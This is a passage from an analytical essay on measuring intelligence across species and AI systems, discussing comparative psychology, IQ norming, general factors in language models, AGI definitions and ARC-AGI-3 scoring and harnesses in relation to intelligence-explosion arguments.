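Comparisons between humans and animals can be unfair in ways other than unequal practice. Buckner's *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* cites a 2007 review by Boesch of experiments on how humans and apes understand other minds, nearly all of which treated the two groups differently. Some compared captive chimpanzees with free-ranging humans. Others tested humans with a member of their own species but chimpanzees with a member of another. In some, only the human subjects had their parents nearby.

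Buckner himself objects to the standard researchers set. He coined the word "anthropofabulation" for the mistake of defining a mental capacity by human performance while exaggerating how well humans usually perform. His main example is theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others. Chimpanzees have some success in responding to what a rival can see when they compete for something, but they mostly fail when the situation calls for cooperation. Sceptics such as the psychologist Daniel Povinelli deny that this is real theory of mind, because they require an ability to reason about mental states across very different situations. Yet Povinelli concedes that people don't rely on this ability in most everyday social interactions.

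Some sceptics similarly hold that an animal remembers a past event only if it can consciously replay it. Buckner replies that humans largely reconstruct events when they remember them, and often include details that never happened.

The sceptics may be right that humans have a special ability that helps explain language and culture, and Buckner accepts that it deserves study. He objects to treating it as the only genuine form of the capacity, because such a strict definition is of little use for understanding how animals behave, or how people behave most of the time. He draws on the philosopher David Hume, who held that any explanation of a mental operation common to humans and animals must apply to both. Researchers should therefore choose criteria they can apply fairly to both, and they may still find that humans pass and animals fail.

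*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* extends the argument to deep neural networks, the kind of program behind most recent AI. Critics scrutinise the machine's performance but rarely examine how researchers chose and scored the human performance they compare it with. This matters for AI+, which a system reaches by surpassing the most intelligent human. If we compare the system with an idealised human who never misremembers and always reasons from first principles, we may deny that it has reached AI+ when it already has.

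### Looking for a scale that spans species

Giving several species the same battery of tests is one way to try to place them on a single scale, which correcting tests one at a time does not do. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), by Herrmann, Call and colleagues, took this approach. According to the news report *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007), the team tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 young children. The children were about two and a half, too young to have started school. The battery had 16 tasks, some physical and some social. The children did better than both ape species on most of the social tasks but not on the physical ones, according to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*.

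The size of the children's lead over the chimpanzees therefore depends on how much each kind of task counts. Suppose a child scores 70 on the physical tasks and 80 on the social ones, while a chimpanzee scores 70 and 40. They tie if only the physical tasks count, but the child leads by 20 points if both kinds count equally and by 40 if only the social tasks count. We can't determine the right weighting from the scores alone. Boesch's complaint applies here too, because the experimenter in the social tasks was human, so only the children were tested by a member of their own species.

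Other species' results on the battery are also hard to interpret. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) tested 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to find them largely comparable to apes. Either these monkeys are more intelligent than people had assumed, or the battery misses what distinguishes apes from monkeys. Chalmers's proposal to admit only measures that agree with intuitive judgements would favour the second explanation. But if we reject every measure that conflicts with our intuitions about animals, we can't discover that those intuitions are wrong.

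Another possible basis for a common scale is the general factor, or *g*, a statistical measure of the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. *A Modular Mind?* cites studies of mice in which a similar factor accounts for 23 to 44% of the variation in performance, compared with about 40% in humans. Researchers have also reported such a factor in dogs, non-human primates and some birds.

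Scientists dispute what these factors represent. Some argue that the mind consists largely of specialised modules that evolved independently. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* notes that performance across a test battery may depend more on learned associations in animals and more on rules in humans, so similar statistics could have different causes. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* identifies a common factor in dogs but describes it as only a statistical construct, which needs validation before anyone can treat it as a candidate for general intelligence.

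Even if mice have general intelligence, their *g* does not measure how far below humans they are. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* explains that *g* is a feature of a population rather than a measure of how general one individual's abilities are. Ability scores estimated in the usual way are also relative to the population tested, so they are not properly comparable between populations, even when both take the same battery of tests. Knowing how far one mouse is above the average mouse, and one person above the average person, does not give us the distance between the two averages.

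This is a serious problem for the definition of AI++, which requires a machine to be as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Neither a shared battery nor *g* measures that distance, and any error in the mouse's score changes the score the machine needs. Suppose the human scores 50 and the mouse 10, so that AI++ begins at 90. If a fairer test gives the mouse 30, AI++ begins at 70, and a machine that scores 80 now counts as AI++ without having improved. If the human and the mouse tied, the machine would only have to equal the human.

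The problem does not affect the restated argument about *G* and *H*, which doesn't involve mice. We also don't need a scale to see that humans do science and mice don't. The comparison with mice shows how large a difference Chalmers has in mind, but it can't help us decide whether a particular machine surpasses humans by that much.

### How testers found the faults

The animal experiments are evidence against the claim that distortion is inescapable, because humans noticed the faults in these tests and improved them when a score conflicted with other evidence. For example, elephants that never used a stick to get food were skilled at scratching themselves with one. Ayumu's result looked less remarkable once critics compared his training with the students'.

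Researchers might keep redesigning a test until the animal passes and then call the last version the fair one. Controls such as the invisible mark on Happy's head reduce this risk because they can show that an apparent success has another cause. But they don't help a researcher decide when to accept that an animal lacks an ability.

These corrections also relied on knowing a lot about the animals, such as how elephants groom themselves and use their trunks. People testing a machine with unfamiliar abilities may not know what to adjust. Fitting a task more closely to one species also makes the result harder to compare with another's, so the changes that made the tests fairer to elephants did not help create a common scale for elephants, humans and mice.

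## IQ tests and other human ability tests given to AI

IQ tests avoid the problem of comparing species, because they compare people only with other people. Researchers now also give IQ tests and other tests of human ability to AI systems. An IQ is a norm-referenced score, meaning that it measures a person's position within a tested population, so the unit depends on people. IQ works well for comparing one person with another, but badly for describing a system far more able than anyone in that population.

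### How an IQ is built

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, recounts that the Paris school system asked the psychologist Alfred Binet, at the start of the twentieth century, for a way to identify pupils who would need extra help. For that purpose Binet only had to know how a pupil compared with other pupils, and modern IQs still rest on such comparisons. The test's publisher gives it to a large sample of people, ranks their raw scores, and converts each rank into a position on a bell-shaped (normal) curve:

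IQ = 100 + 15*z*

Here *z* is how many standard deviations (a measure of spread) above the average someone with that rank would be. Someone who does better than 97.7% of people is two standard deviations above the average, so their IQ is 130, and higher IQs quickly become very rare.

| IQ | Standard deviations above average | People at or above this level |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
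| 160 | 4 | 1 in 31,600 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 200 | 6.67 | 1 in 76 billion |

There are about eight billion people, so on this definition the most intelligent person alive has an IQ of around 195. A machine that outscores everyone is above 100% of the population, and the formula has no finite value for that, whether the machine is slightly better than the best human or a million times better. In practice the limit is much lower. If the publisher tests 2,000 people, the top scorer has an IQ of about 149, and any higher IQ is extrapolated from the normal curve.

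Ratios of IQs are meaningless. Someone with an IQ of 150 is not one and a half times as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 100, because psychologists chose 100 as the average for convenience. If they had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people would score 833 and 500, a ratio of 1.67.

The step from an IQ of 100 to 115 is the same size as the step from 145 to 160 because the publisher fitted the scores to a curve, and nobody has shown that the two steps involve equal amounts of ability. An IQ test could therefore show that a machine outscores every human, which is relevant to AI+, but it doesn't provide the comparison of gaps needed for AI++ or the ratios needed for a self-amplifying capacity.

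### From one score to other abilities

People care about IQ mainly because of what it predicts. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a few underlying quantities that would account for such correlations. In people, the largest of these is the general factor, *g*, which accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in scores.

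A simplified case shows where such percentages come from. If *k* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the largest component of their scores accounts for a share of the variation equal to

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*.

With ten tests and a correlation of 0.45, the share is about 50%. With ten unrelated tests, it is 10%. The share is therefore mostly another measure of how strongly the tests correlate, and it does not explain why they do.

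*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) separates the statistical pattern called *g* from the question of what causes it. The pattern is very well established. General factors from test batteries that psychologists constructed independently correlate above 0.95, and *g* predicts job performance, education and health. Whether a single mental capacity causes the pattern is disputed. Different tests may draw on overlapping sets of processes, or abilities may help one another to develop. The cause hardly matters to a school or an employer, because a high score on one test is evidence about a person's other abilities as long as that person resembles the people who supplied the correlations.

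Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, call IQ-type tests "highly anthropocentric" because they rely on the assumption that the subject is not just a collection of algorithms for answering IQ questions. This is true of people and even apes, but it may not be true of an AI system. A programmer could write separate routines for number sequences, shapes and verbal analogies, and the resulting program might earn a respectable IQ while being nearly useless at anything else.

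Language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text, so nobody has to write such routines for them. But their training data can include similar tests and the material they are based on, so a high score may come partly from memory, as with the program that stored old exam papers. Roitblat compares the models to students preparing for the SAT, the American college entrance test. The test's owner says that twenty hours of practice adds 115 points, and a language model has had far more practice material than any student could memorise in that time. He argues that training removes the correlations that make the tests predictive in people, and that the tests therefore have no validity for machines.

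That conclusion is too strong. Practice gives us a reason to distrust a score, but researchers can check whether the score still predicts other abilities by testing the same systems on other tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the safer claim that IQ-type puzzles correlate with broader abilities in one species at best, and that we can't assume the same correlation elsewhere. This limits Chalmers's first reply to Dennett, because someone still has to show that a machine's IQ captures something people care about, as a person's does.

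### How recent models do

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh adapted three tests that psychologists use on people and gave them to ten AI models from 2025. One was Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard test of reasoning about unfamiliar problems. The subject sees a three-by-three grid of patterns with the last one missing and works out which pattern completes it. The researchers made one version with pictures and another with strings of characters.

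People scored higher on the pictures than on the strings, and the models did the reverse. People average 81% on the pictures, but nine people who tried the strings with eight answer choices scored 43%. On that version, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 54% and xAI's Grok 4 Fast scored 69%. Across the three tests, the best models matched or exceeded the human range on text, and most of their shortfall came from images. Whether people or models look more intelligent therefore depends heavily on the format. Scores also changed when the models had to write the missing string themselves. GPT-5 rose to about 60%, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 56% to 38%.

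In another test, subjects open boxes one at a time to find hidden tokens, and lose marks for reopening a box they already know is empty. People have to remember which boxes they have opened. The models keep no memory between turns, so the researchers showed them the full history of moves. This removed the part people find hardest, and eleven people given the same history scored almost perfectly. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw the boxes as images, but 0.99 when a written description accompanied them.

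The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf have described two anthropocentric biases in how people judge language models. The first is overlooking an incidental obstacle that stops a model from showing an ability it has. The second is denying that a model's way of doing a task is real competence because people do it differently. Concluding from the score of 0.63 that GPT-5 can't search systematically could be an example of the first, like concluding that elephants can't recognise themselves after testing them with a small, distant mirror.

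Haznitrama and colleagues argue instead that the written description added no new information, so the models must have had trouble using information they already had. As evidence, they report that the stronger models mostly reopened boxes they should have ruled out, while weaker ones more often made basic errors such as naming boxes that didn't exist. But a model that misreads which boxes are open would also reopen them, so these errors don't show whether the fault is in reasoning or visual perception.

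The study also provides some evidence on Roitblat's claim. The models' average score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on eleven ordinary AI benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), so human tests can predict something about machines. But scores on the picture version of Raven's test correlated with that benchmark average at only 0.09, even though Raven's is one of the tests psychologists trust most to measure general ability in people. Ten models are too few to show that Raven's scores are unrelated to general ability in AI, but the low correlation is a good reason not to assume that they are related.

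### A definition of AGI built from human abilities

One response to the weaknesses of any single test is to give a machine every test. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord and his colleague Bettina Schimanski proposed counting a system as intelligent if and only if it excels at every established, validated test of human intelligence. Legg and Hutter object that once we go beyond the standard tests, we again have to decide what to include.

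*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It specifies those abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of factor analyses of human test scores. The theory puts *g* at the top, a set of broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and many narrow abilities below those. The paper gives ten broad abilities a weight of 10% each and scores each one by adding up points for the narrow abilities within it.

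| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

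An advantage of this approach is that developers can't choose the abilities to suit their own systems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of rival definitions of AGI, credits it with fixing the ten areas in advance, so that a system can't pass by excelling at only a few. But the paper points out that although the theory of human abilities predates the dispute about AI, people chose the tests and weights later, with AI in mind. It also notes that breadth across ten areas is not the same as the ability to cope with unfamiliar conditions.

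Hendrycks and colleagues left bodily abilities such as touch and the control of movement off their list. They dropped six physical or sensory areas in all, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). This removes some tasks that only a human body could do. But they added no ability that humans lack, and a theory based on human test scores was unlikely to include one. Hearing is still on the list, so a well-educated deaf adult would lose most of the points for auditory processing and further points for auditory working memory, and could not reach 100%. Speed also earns up to ten points, although Chalmers stipulated that running faster does not by itself make a system more intelligent.

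The zeros for long-term memory may reflect the second of Millière and Rathkopf's biases. Language models usually can't store new experiences permanently, so developers give them large amounts of earlier text to reread or let them search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and give no credit for them. Refusing credit would be a prejudice about method if the workarounds did everything human memory does, but the researchers point out that rereading takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. The zero is fair as long as that remains true, but it would be hard to defend if a system managed months of work by keeping excellent notes.

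The score's main limitation for assessing claims about superhuman AI is its ceiling. The maximum, 100%, represents a highly proficient well-educated person, not the most intelligent human. GPT-5 already has all ten points for mathematics, so a system that solved every open problem in mathematics would score no higher in that subject. The score therefore can't show that a system is AI+, let alone AI++. Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend it to, and they define superintelligence separately.

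They also define "recursive AI", which could carry out all AI research without human input, and say it may arrive before or after AGI. If recursive AI came first, an intelligence explosion could begin while the best system still scored well below 100%, so a low score is weak evidence that an explosion is far off.

A test could use a machine instead of people as its reference point. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) does this with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small language model, which certified 51 of the 107 valid puzzles. Replacing the human reference changes where the scale starts. The test may be able to challenge much stronger models than Qwen3-14B, but its range above that model is still limited.

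### One profile, two totals

Adding up the points assumes that strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% overall and nothing for long-term memory would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the full profile alongside the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes the total itself. He replaces the ordinary average of the ten scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ with

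((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/*p*).

When *p* = 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more, and at *p* = −1 a single score near zero pulls it almost to zero. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* between −1 and 1. GPT-5 drops from 58% (the total he used) to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%.

Fourati's motive is sensible, since a mind that can't store memories will fail at many things however good it is at mathematics. But his figures depend on what he substitutes for a score of zero, which would make some of the averages zero or undefined. He uses one millionth, though nobody can measure memory finely enough to say whether that is more accurate than one hundredth. At *p* = 0, where the formula becomes the geometric mean, one millionth gives GPT-5 a score of 16%, while one hundredth would give it about 39%.

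### A general factor among language models

The theory behind the AGI score is based on how abilities correlate in people. Several researchers have tested whether abilities also correlate in AI by treating language models as test-takers. Ilić and Gignac downloaded results for 3,862 models in March 2024 and removed near-copies, leaving 591. They chose twelve tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Scores on the tests correlated positively, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in a factor analysis that checked a structure specified in advance. Larger models scored higher on this factor, with diminishing returns.

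Haznitrama and colleagues did a similar analysis of 156 models and ten benchmarks without specifying the structure in advance. One factor was enough, and it accounted for 75% of the variance. Krakauer had complete results for only 19 models on five benchmarks, and a single component accounted for 90% of the variance. With five tests, that corresponds to an average correlation between tests of about 0.88, roughly twice the average for humans.

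Some analyses find more than one factor. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues examined 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling, described the results better than one. In 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI found one dominant dimension in its benchmark data and a smaller one that separated Anthropic's Claude models from the others.

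Krakauer's data also suggest that the general factor may be weakening. On four benchmarks, the largest component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onward, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Such training could explain the drop if it helps with mathematics more than with general knowledge. But the later figure comes from four models, and Krakauer treats it as tentative. Scores near the top of a benchmark also leave little room for models to differ, which can weaken correlations even if the underlying abilities remain closely linked.

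On balance, these results count against the expectation that machines' abilities would be less closely correlated than people's. They also give some support to Chalmers's tracking premise that a rise in a self-amplifying capacity, *G*, eventually brings a rise in a capacity people care about, *H*. They fit the weaker form of the premise especially well, since it requires *G* and *H* to rise together only within one family of systems, such as language models.

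But abilities can correlate without one causing the other. Among children aged 4 to 14, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Krakauer points out that newer language models, like older children, are better at almost everything, that they learn from overlapping text, and that companies work to improve scores on known benchmarks. The abilities may therefore improve together because developers work on all of them at once. If so, the correlation could disappear once AI systems took over development and improved only the abilities that helped them build better successors.

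The choice of benchmarks matters too. People select tasks that interest them and that they can mark, and most tasks in these studies are written questions. If several test much the same thing, a strong general factor is unsurprising. A wider selection might not give the same result, since Krakauer found almost no correlation (0.04) between a programming benchmark and a set of hard general-knowledge questions.

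Even a perfect correlation would not establish strict tracking, which requires *H* to grow at least in proportion to *G*. Suppose three systems score 1, 2 and 3 on *G* and 101, 102 and 103 on *H*. The correlation is exactly 1, but *H* rises by only 2% when *G* triples. This is possible because proportionality depends on a scale's zero point, which has no effect on correlation. The benchmarks also measure what a model can do, whereas the explosion argument depends on what it can build.

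A general factor also doesn't indicate a group's level of ability. Ilić and Gignac note that it appears among people of all abilities, so it could also appear among very weak models. Krakauer gives each model a score on the general component, from 0 for the weakest in his sample to 100 for the strongest, with GPT-4 at 58. But like an IQ, this score is relative to the others tested, so adding a much stronger model would lower GPT-4's score even if GPT-4 stayed the same.

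### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that any single quantity could capture how intelligent an AI system is. They understand intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and general intelligence as that capacity across a wide range of goals and environments. There are very many goals and environments, and no principled way to count them or weigh them against each other. They say one model could give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another model that is about equally plausible would give a very different result. Fourati's recalculation is a real example, in which the same ten scores for GPT-5 yield 58% by one method and 24% by another.

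Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", depending on how much a system thinks and acts like us. A strange system may have superhuman insight and still make errors that few people would make. For instance, an image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle after someone alters a few details too small for people to see. Critics take such errors to show that the classifier understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, yet nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. They also cite experiments in which classifiers responded consistently to real features of the images that people can't detect.

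Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* argues that AI's abilities seem uneven and people's don't because we have made ourselves the standard. People's abilities are also uneven. We understand speech and recognise objects without effort, but we read slowly and do arithmetic badly.

The strong general factor in language models shows that one number can summarise many of the differences between them. This seems to contradict Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who expect a single scale to lose a great deal of information when abilities correlate weakly. But the same number may not work for comparing a language model with a person. Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 on text and 10, 15 and 20 on images, while a person scores 50 and 90. The two abilities correlate perfectly among the models, so we can rank them. But all three models score much lower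 on images than on text, while the person scores higher on images, so whether the best model is more intelligent than the person depends on how much weight we give to images.

Some evidence suggests that AI is becoming less strange. Haznitrama and colleagues checked whether the conditions that were hard for people were also hard for each model. For eight of the ten models, they found no relation or the reverse one. But for GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the pattern of difficulty matched people's about as closely as people's patterns matched one another. A match on three tests doesn't show that these models think like people, but it is evidence against assuming that AI must become stranger as it improves.

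In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued that AI already has human-level intelligence. They held that general intelligence does not require perfection or expertise in every field, since no human has either. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could accept much of this, because they also deny that odd mistakes disqualify a system. The two groups disagree about whether "human-level" refers to a definite level. If it means roughly as broad and capable as people overall, the claim is defensible but depends on how one weighs strengths against weaknesses. If it means matching a typical adult at each basic ability, GPT-5 did not qualify, because it scored zero for storing memories.

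The objection to a single scale is weaker against Good's idea of an ultraintelligent machine, which doesn't depend on a single score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't rule out such a machine, but they think it much less likely than one that far exceeds us at many things and remains worse at others. A machine with such uneven abilities might never clearly count as AI+, because people could always point to something it does badly. But if designing AI were among its strengths, it could still start an intelligence explosion.

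## ARC-AGI, a test tied to humans on purpose

IQ tests are human-centred because psychologists made them for people. The AI researcher François Chollet deliberately tied his ARC-AGI tests to humans, on the principle that a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary" (*On the Measure of Intelligence*, 2019). During 2026, the best score on the newest test, ARC-AGI-3, rose from almost zero to 100%.

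### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet argues that skill at chess shows an ability to learn in a person but not in a program, because a program's developers can give it skill at any task they know in advance by building in knowledge or adding training data. For example, OpenAI trained a program on 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2, and it beat top players. When the public could play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

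Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over a stated scope of tasks. In simplified form, each task in the scope contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average of these contributions. Value is how much we care about the task. Priors are the part of the solution that the system contained before it started learning, and experience is the relevant new information it received while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how much a solution has to add to the simplest program that handles the training examples.

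Suppose the training examples are two points on a line, −0.75 with the label "false" and 0.15 with the label "true". The simplest rule that fits them is "true if above zero". That rule fails if the next point is −0.1 and its correct label is "true". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one labels the new point correctly. A task has no generalisation difficulty if the simplest rule that fits the training examples also works on new points.

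Suppose two systems start with priors of 0.2 and reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.5, but one needs 0.6 of experience and the other 0.2. With value and skill both set at 1, they score 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, so the second is twice as intelligent on this task. Unlike an IQ, this measure has meaningful ratios, and its scores can go above the best human's. But nobody can calculate it exactly, because Chollet defines its terms by the lengths of the shortest possible programs, and there is no general method for finding those. The ARC-AGI tests use much simpler scores.

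### Why the frame has to be human

The formula does not determine which tasks belong in the scope or how much each is worth, and Chollet calls that choice subjective. To measure human-like intelligence, he gives a high value to tasks that matter to people and none to the rest. He says these are the only tasks we can meaningfully assess at present, so he rejects Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which aims to put every system on one absolute scale.

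Chollet's position is stronger than Chalmers's first reply, that a human-centred measure still captures something people care about. Chollet holds that intelligence exists only relative to a scope, so there is no scope-independent intelligence for a human-centred measure to distort. If he is right, Dennett's objection fails, but Chalmers's second reply also becomes less appealing, because taking humans out of a measure only replaces one scope with another.

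Chollet argues more convincingly that a measure of intelligence needs a scope than that the scope must be human. Any average over tasks has to weight them somehow. The claim that the tasks must be human-relevant is a practical one, based on what researchers can assess today, and it could stop being true.

"Human-relevant" tasks also include some that humans can't do. People want to know how proteins fold and what the product of two ten-digit numbers is, though they are bad at working out either in their heads. A measure could be limited to tasks that matter to people and still include some far beyond any human's ability. But the ARC-AGI tests include only tasks that people can solve.

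The tests also limit what a solver needs to know beforehand. Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology, describes assumptions people seem to be born with. We expect objects to hold together and not to vanish, and agents to pursue goals. We can compare and add small numbers, and we have a basic sense of distance, direction and what is inside what. Chollet's tasks draw only on this knowledge, so they use no words, arrows or other symbols that people have to learn. He notes that other primates largely share it, which makes the content of the tests less specifically human than a vocabulary test's.

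### Whether human intelligence is general

Chollet thinks a measure of intelligence needs a scope partly because human intelligence has one. He compares human intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to do well at other sports, so a researcher could extract a general factor of fitness, but even the fittest person couldn't survive on the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when they look for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point next.

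The AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar point on a podcast in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that "general intelligence" really means human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised, and that our sense of being general is an illusion. His example was chess, which people play badly because they can't keep enough possible moves in memory.

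Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but he called brains "extremely general" because their architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess. LeCun and his co-authors later answered that even under ideal conditions the brain covers "an infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*.

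The fraction is tiny only if every possible problem counts equally, and most possible problems, such as guessing the next entry in a random list, have no pattern that anyone could learn. Chollet cites a theorem that all methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, but he accepts that the tasks in our universe are not an even sample of those problems. Hassabis's argument is also weak, because a laptop with unlimited time and memory could run any program, and nobody calls it generally intelligent for that reason. Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, and the route-finding example shows that human efficiency can fall sharply after a small change to the task.

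If LeCun and Chollet are right, machines have more room to surpass people than a test of human abilities would reveal. In 2019, Chollet saw no reason to assume that human efficiency is an upper limit and allowed that people might build systems that generalise better than humans or cover a wider scope.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

In the first two ARC-AGI tests, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3*, a paper from Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation (2026), gives evidence that AI models had learned this format from training. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the tests' colour code in its reasoning although the prompt didn't mention it.

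ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small games, which the foundation calls environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help. The foundation published 25 of the games and kept 110 private. It made the private ones different so that practice on the public ones would be of limited use.

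Before the launch, 486 members of the public tried 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed the first time they encountered them. By saying that humans can solve 100% of the games, the foundation means that some people have solved each one. The selection process guaranteed this, because games too hard for the testers went back to their designers. This process therefore ties the test to humans more closely than the content of the games does.

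The score compares numbers of actions. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of actions the AI took, the AI's score for that level is

min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

An AI that takes 20 actions where the human baseline is 10 scores 25%. The baseline is roughly the median among the people who completed the level. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that at launch it was the second-best of the ten players, and the foundation relaxed it within a month. The score therefore depends on human performance and on which humans the testers choose.

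Only moves in the game count as actions, so an AI can reason for any length of time between moves. This fits Chalmers's stipulation that running faster does not make a system more intelligent. It also fits part of Chollet's definition, since the number of moves is a rough measure of experience. But the definition also divides by priors, which the score doesn't measure. The foundation relies instead on the games being unfamiliar. If a developer trained a model on a million similar games, the model would need fewer moves and would score as more intelligent.

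### What the cap hides

The score has two caps. The first limits *h*/*a* to 1.15, so a system can't earn a very high score by finding, say, a two-move exploit on a single level. The second limits each game's score to 100%, so the total can't exceed 100% either. A system that matches the human baseline on every level scores 100%, the same as one that needs a tenth as many moves.

A system can get a full score without matching the baseline on every level. Later levels carry more weight, and in a five-level game the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. By the published formula, a system that is 15% more efficient than the baseline on the first four levels can take two-thirds more moves than the baseline on the fifth and still score 100%.

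Removing the caps would help only a little, because each level takes a minimum number of moves to finish. If the human baseline is 20 moves and the shortest solution is 8, no system can be more than two and a half times as efficient as the baseline, however intelligent it is. The measure therefore couldn't show that a system is as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice. It could show that a system is AI+ in this one respect, but only if the baseline were the most intelligent human. The foundation used ten members of the public for each game.

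### From 0.50% to 100%

The table gives the main results on the semi-private set, 55 of the private games that the foundation uses to test commercial models. The score depends heavily on the harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. In the standard harness, a model keeps only its written notes from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning and summarise long histories.

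| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The rise from 0.50% to 30.16% is a factor of 60, but Claude Opus 5 wasn't necessarily 60 times as good as Opus 4.6, because doubling a model's efficiency on a level quadruples its score there, up to the cap, and a level the model never finishes scores zero. Here too, the choice of scale affects how explosive the progress looks.

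Many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those figures come from different harnesses. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. OpenAI had already reported 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol with settings like those of the adapter. In the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result in the standard harness.

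According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings available to every customer but rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test. Such harnesses can be very misleading. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

The adapter gives the better comparison with people, on the principle that a fair interface neither adds information about the task nor hides any. It includes no hints about the games, and it lets the model keep its thoughts between moves, as the human players could. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. Other features of the interface may matter too. The foundation holds that perceiving the grids is not what limits models, whereas *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*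 (2026) argues that perception affects scores more than planning does. The Duke result supports the foundation's view for one game, but it can't show why the model fails in games where it fails with or without help.

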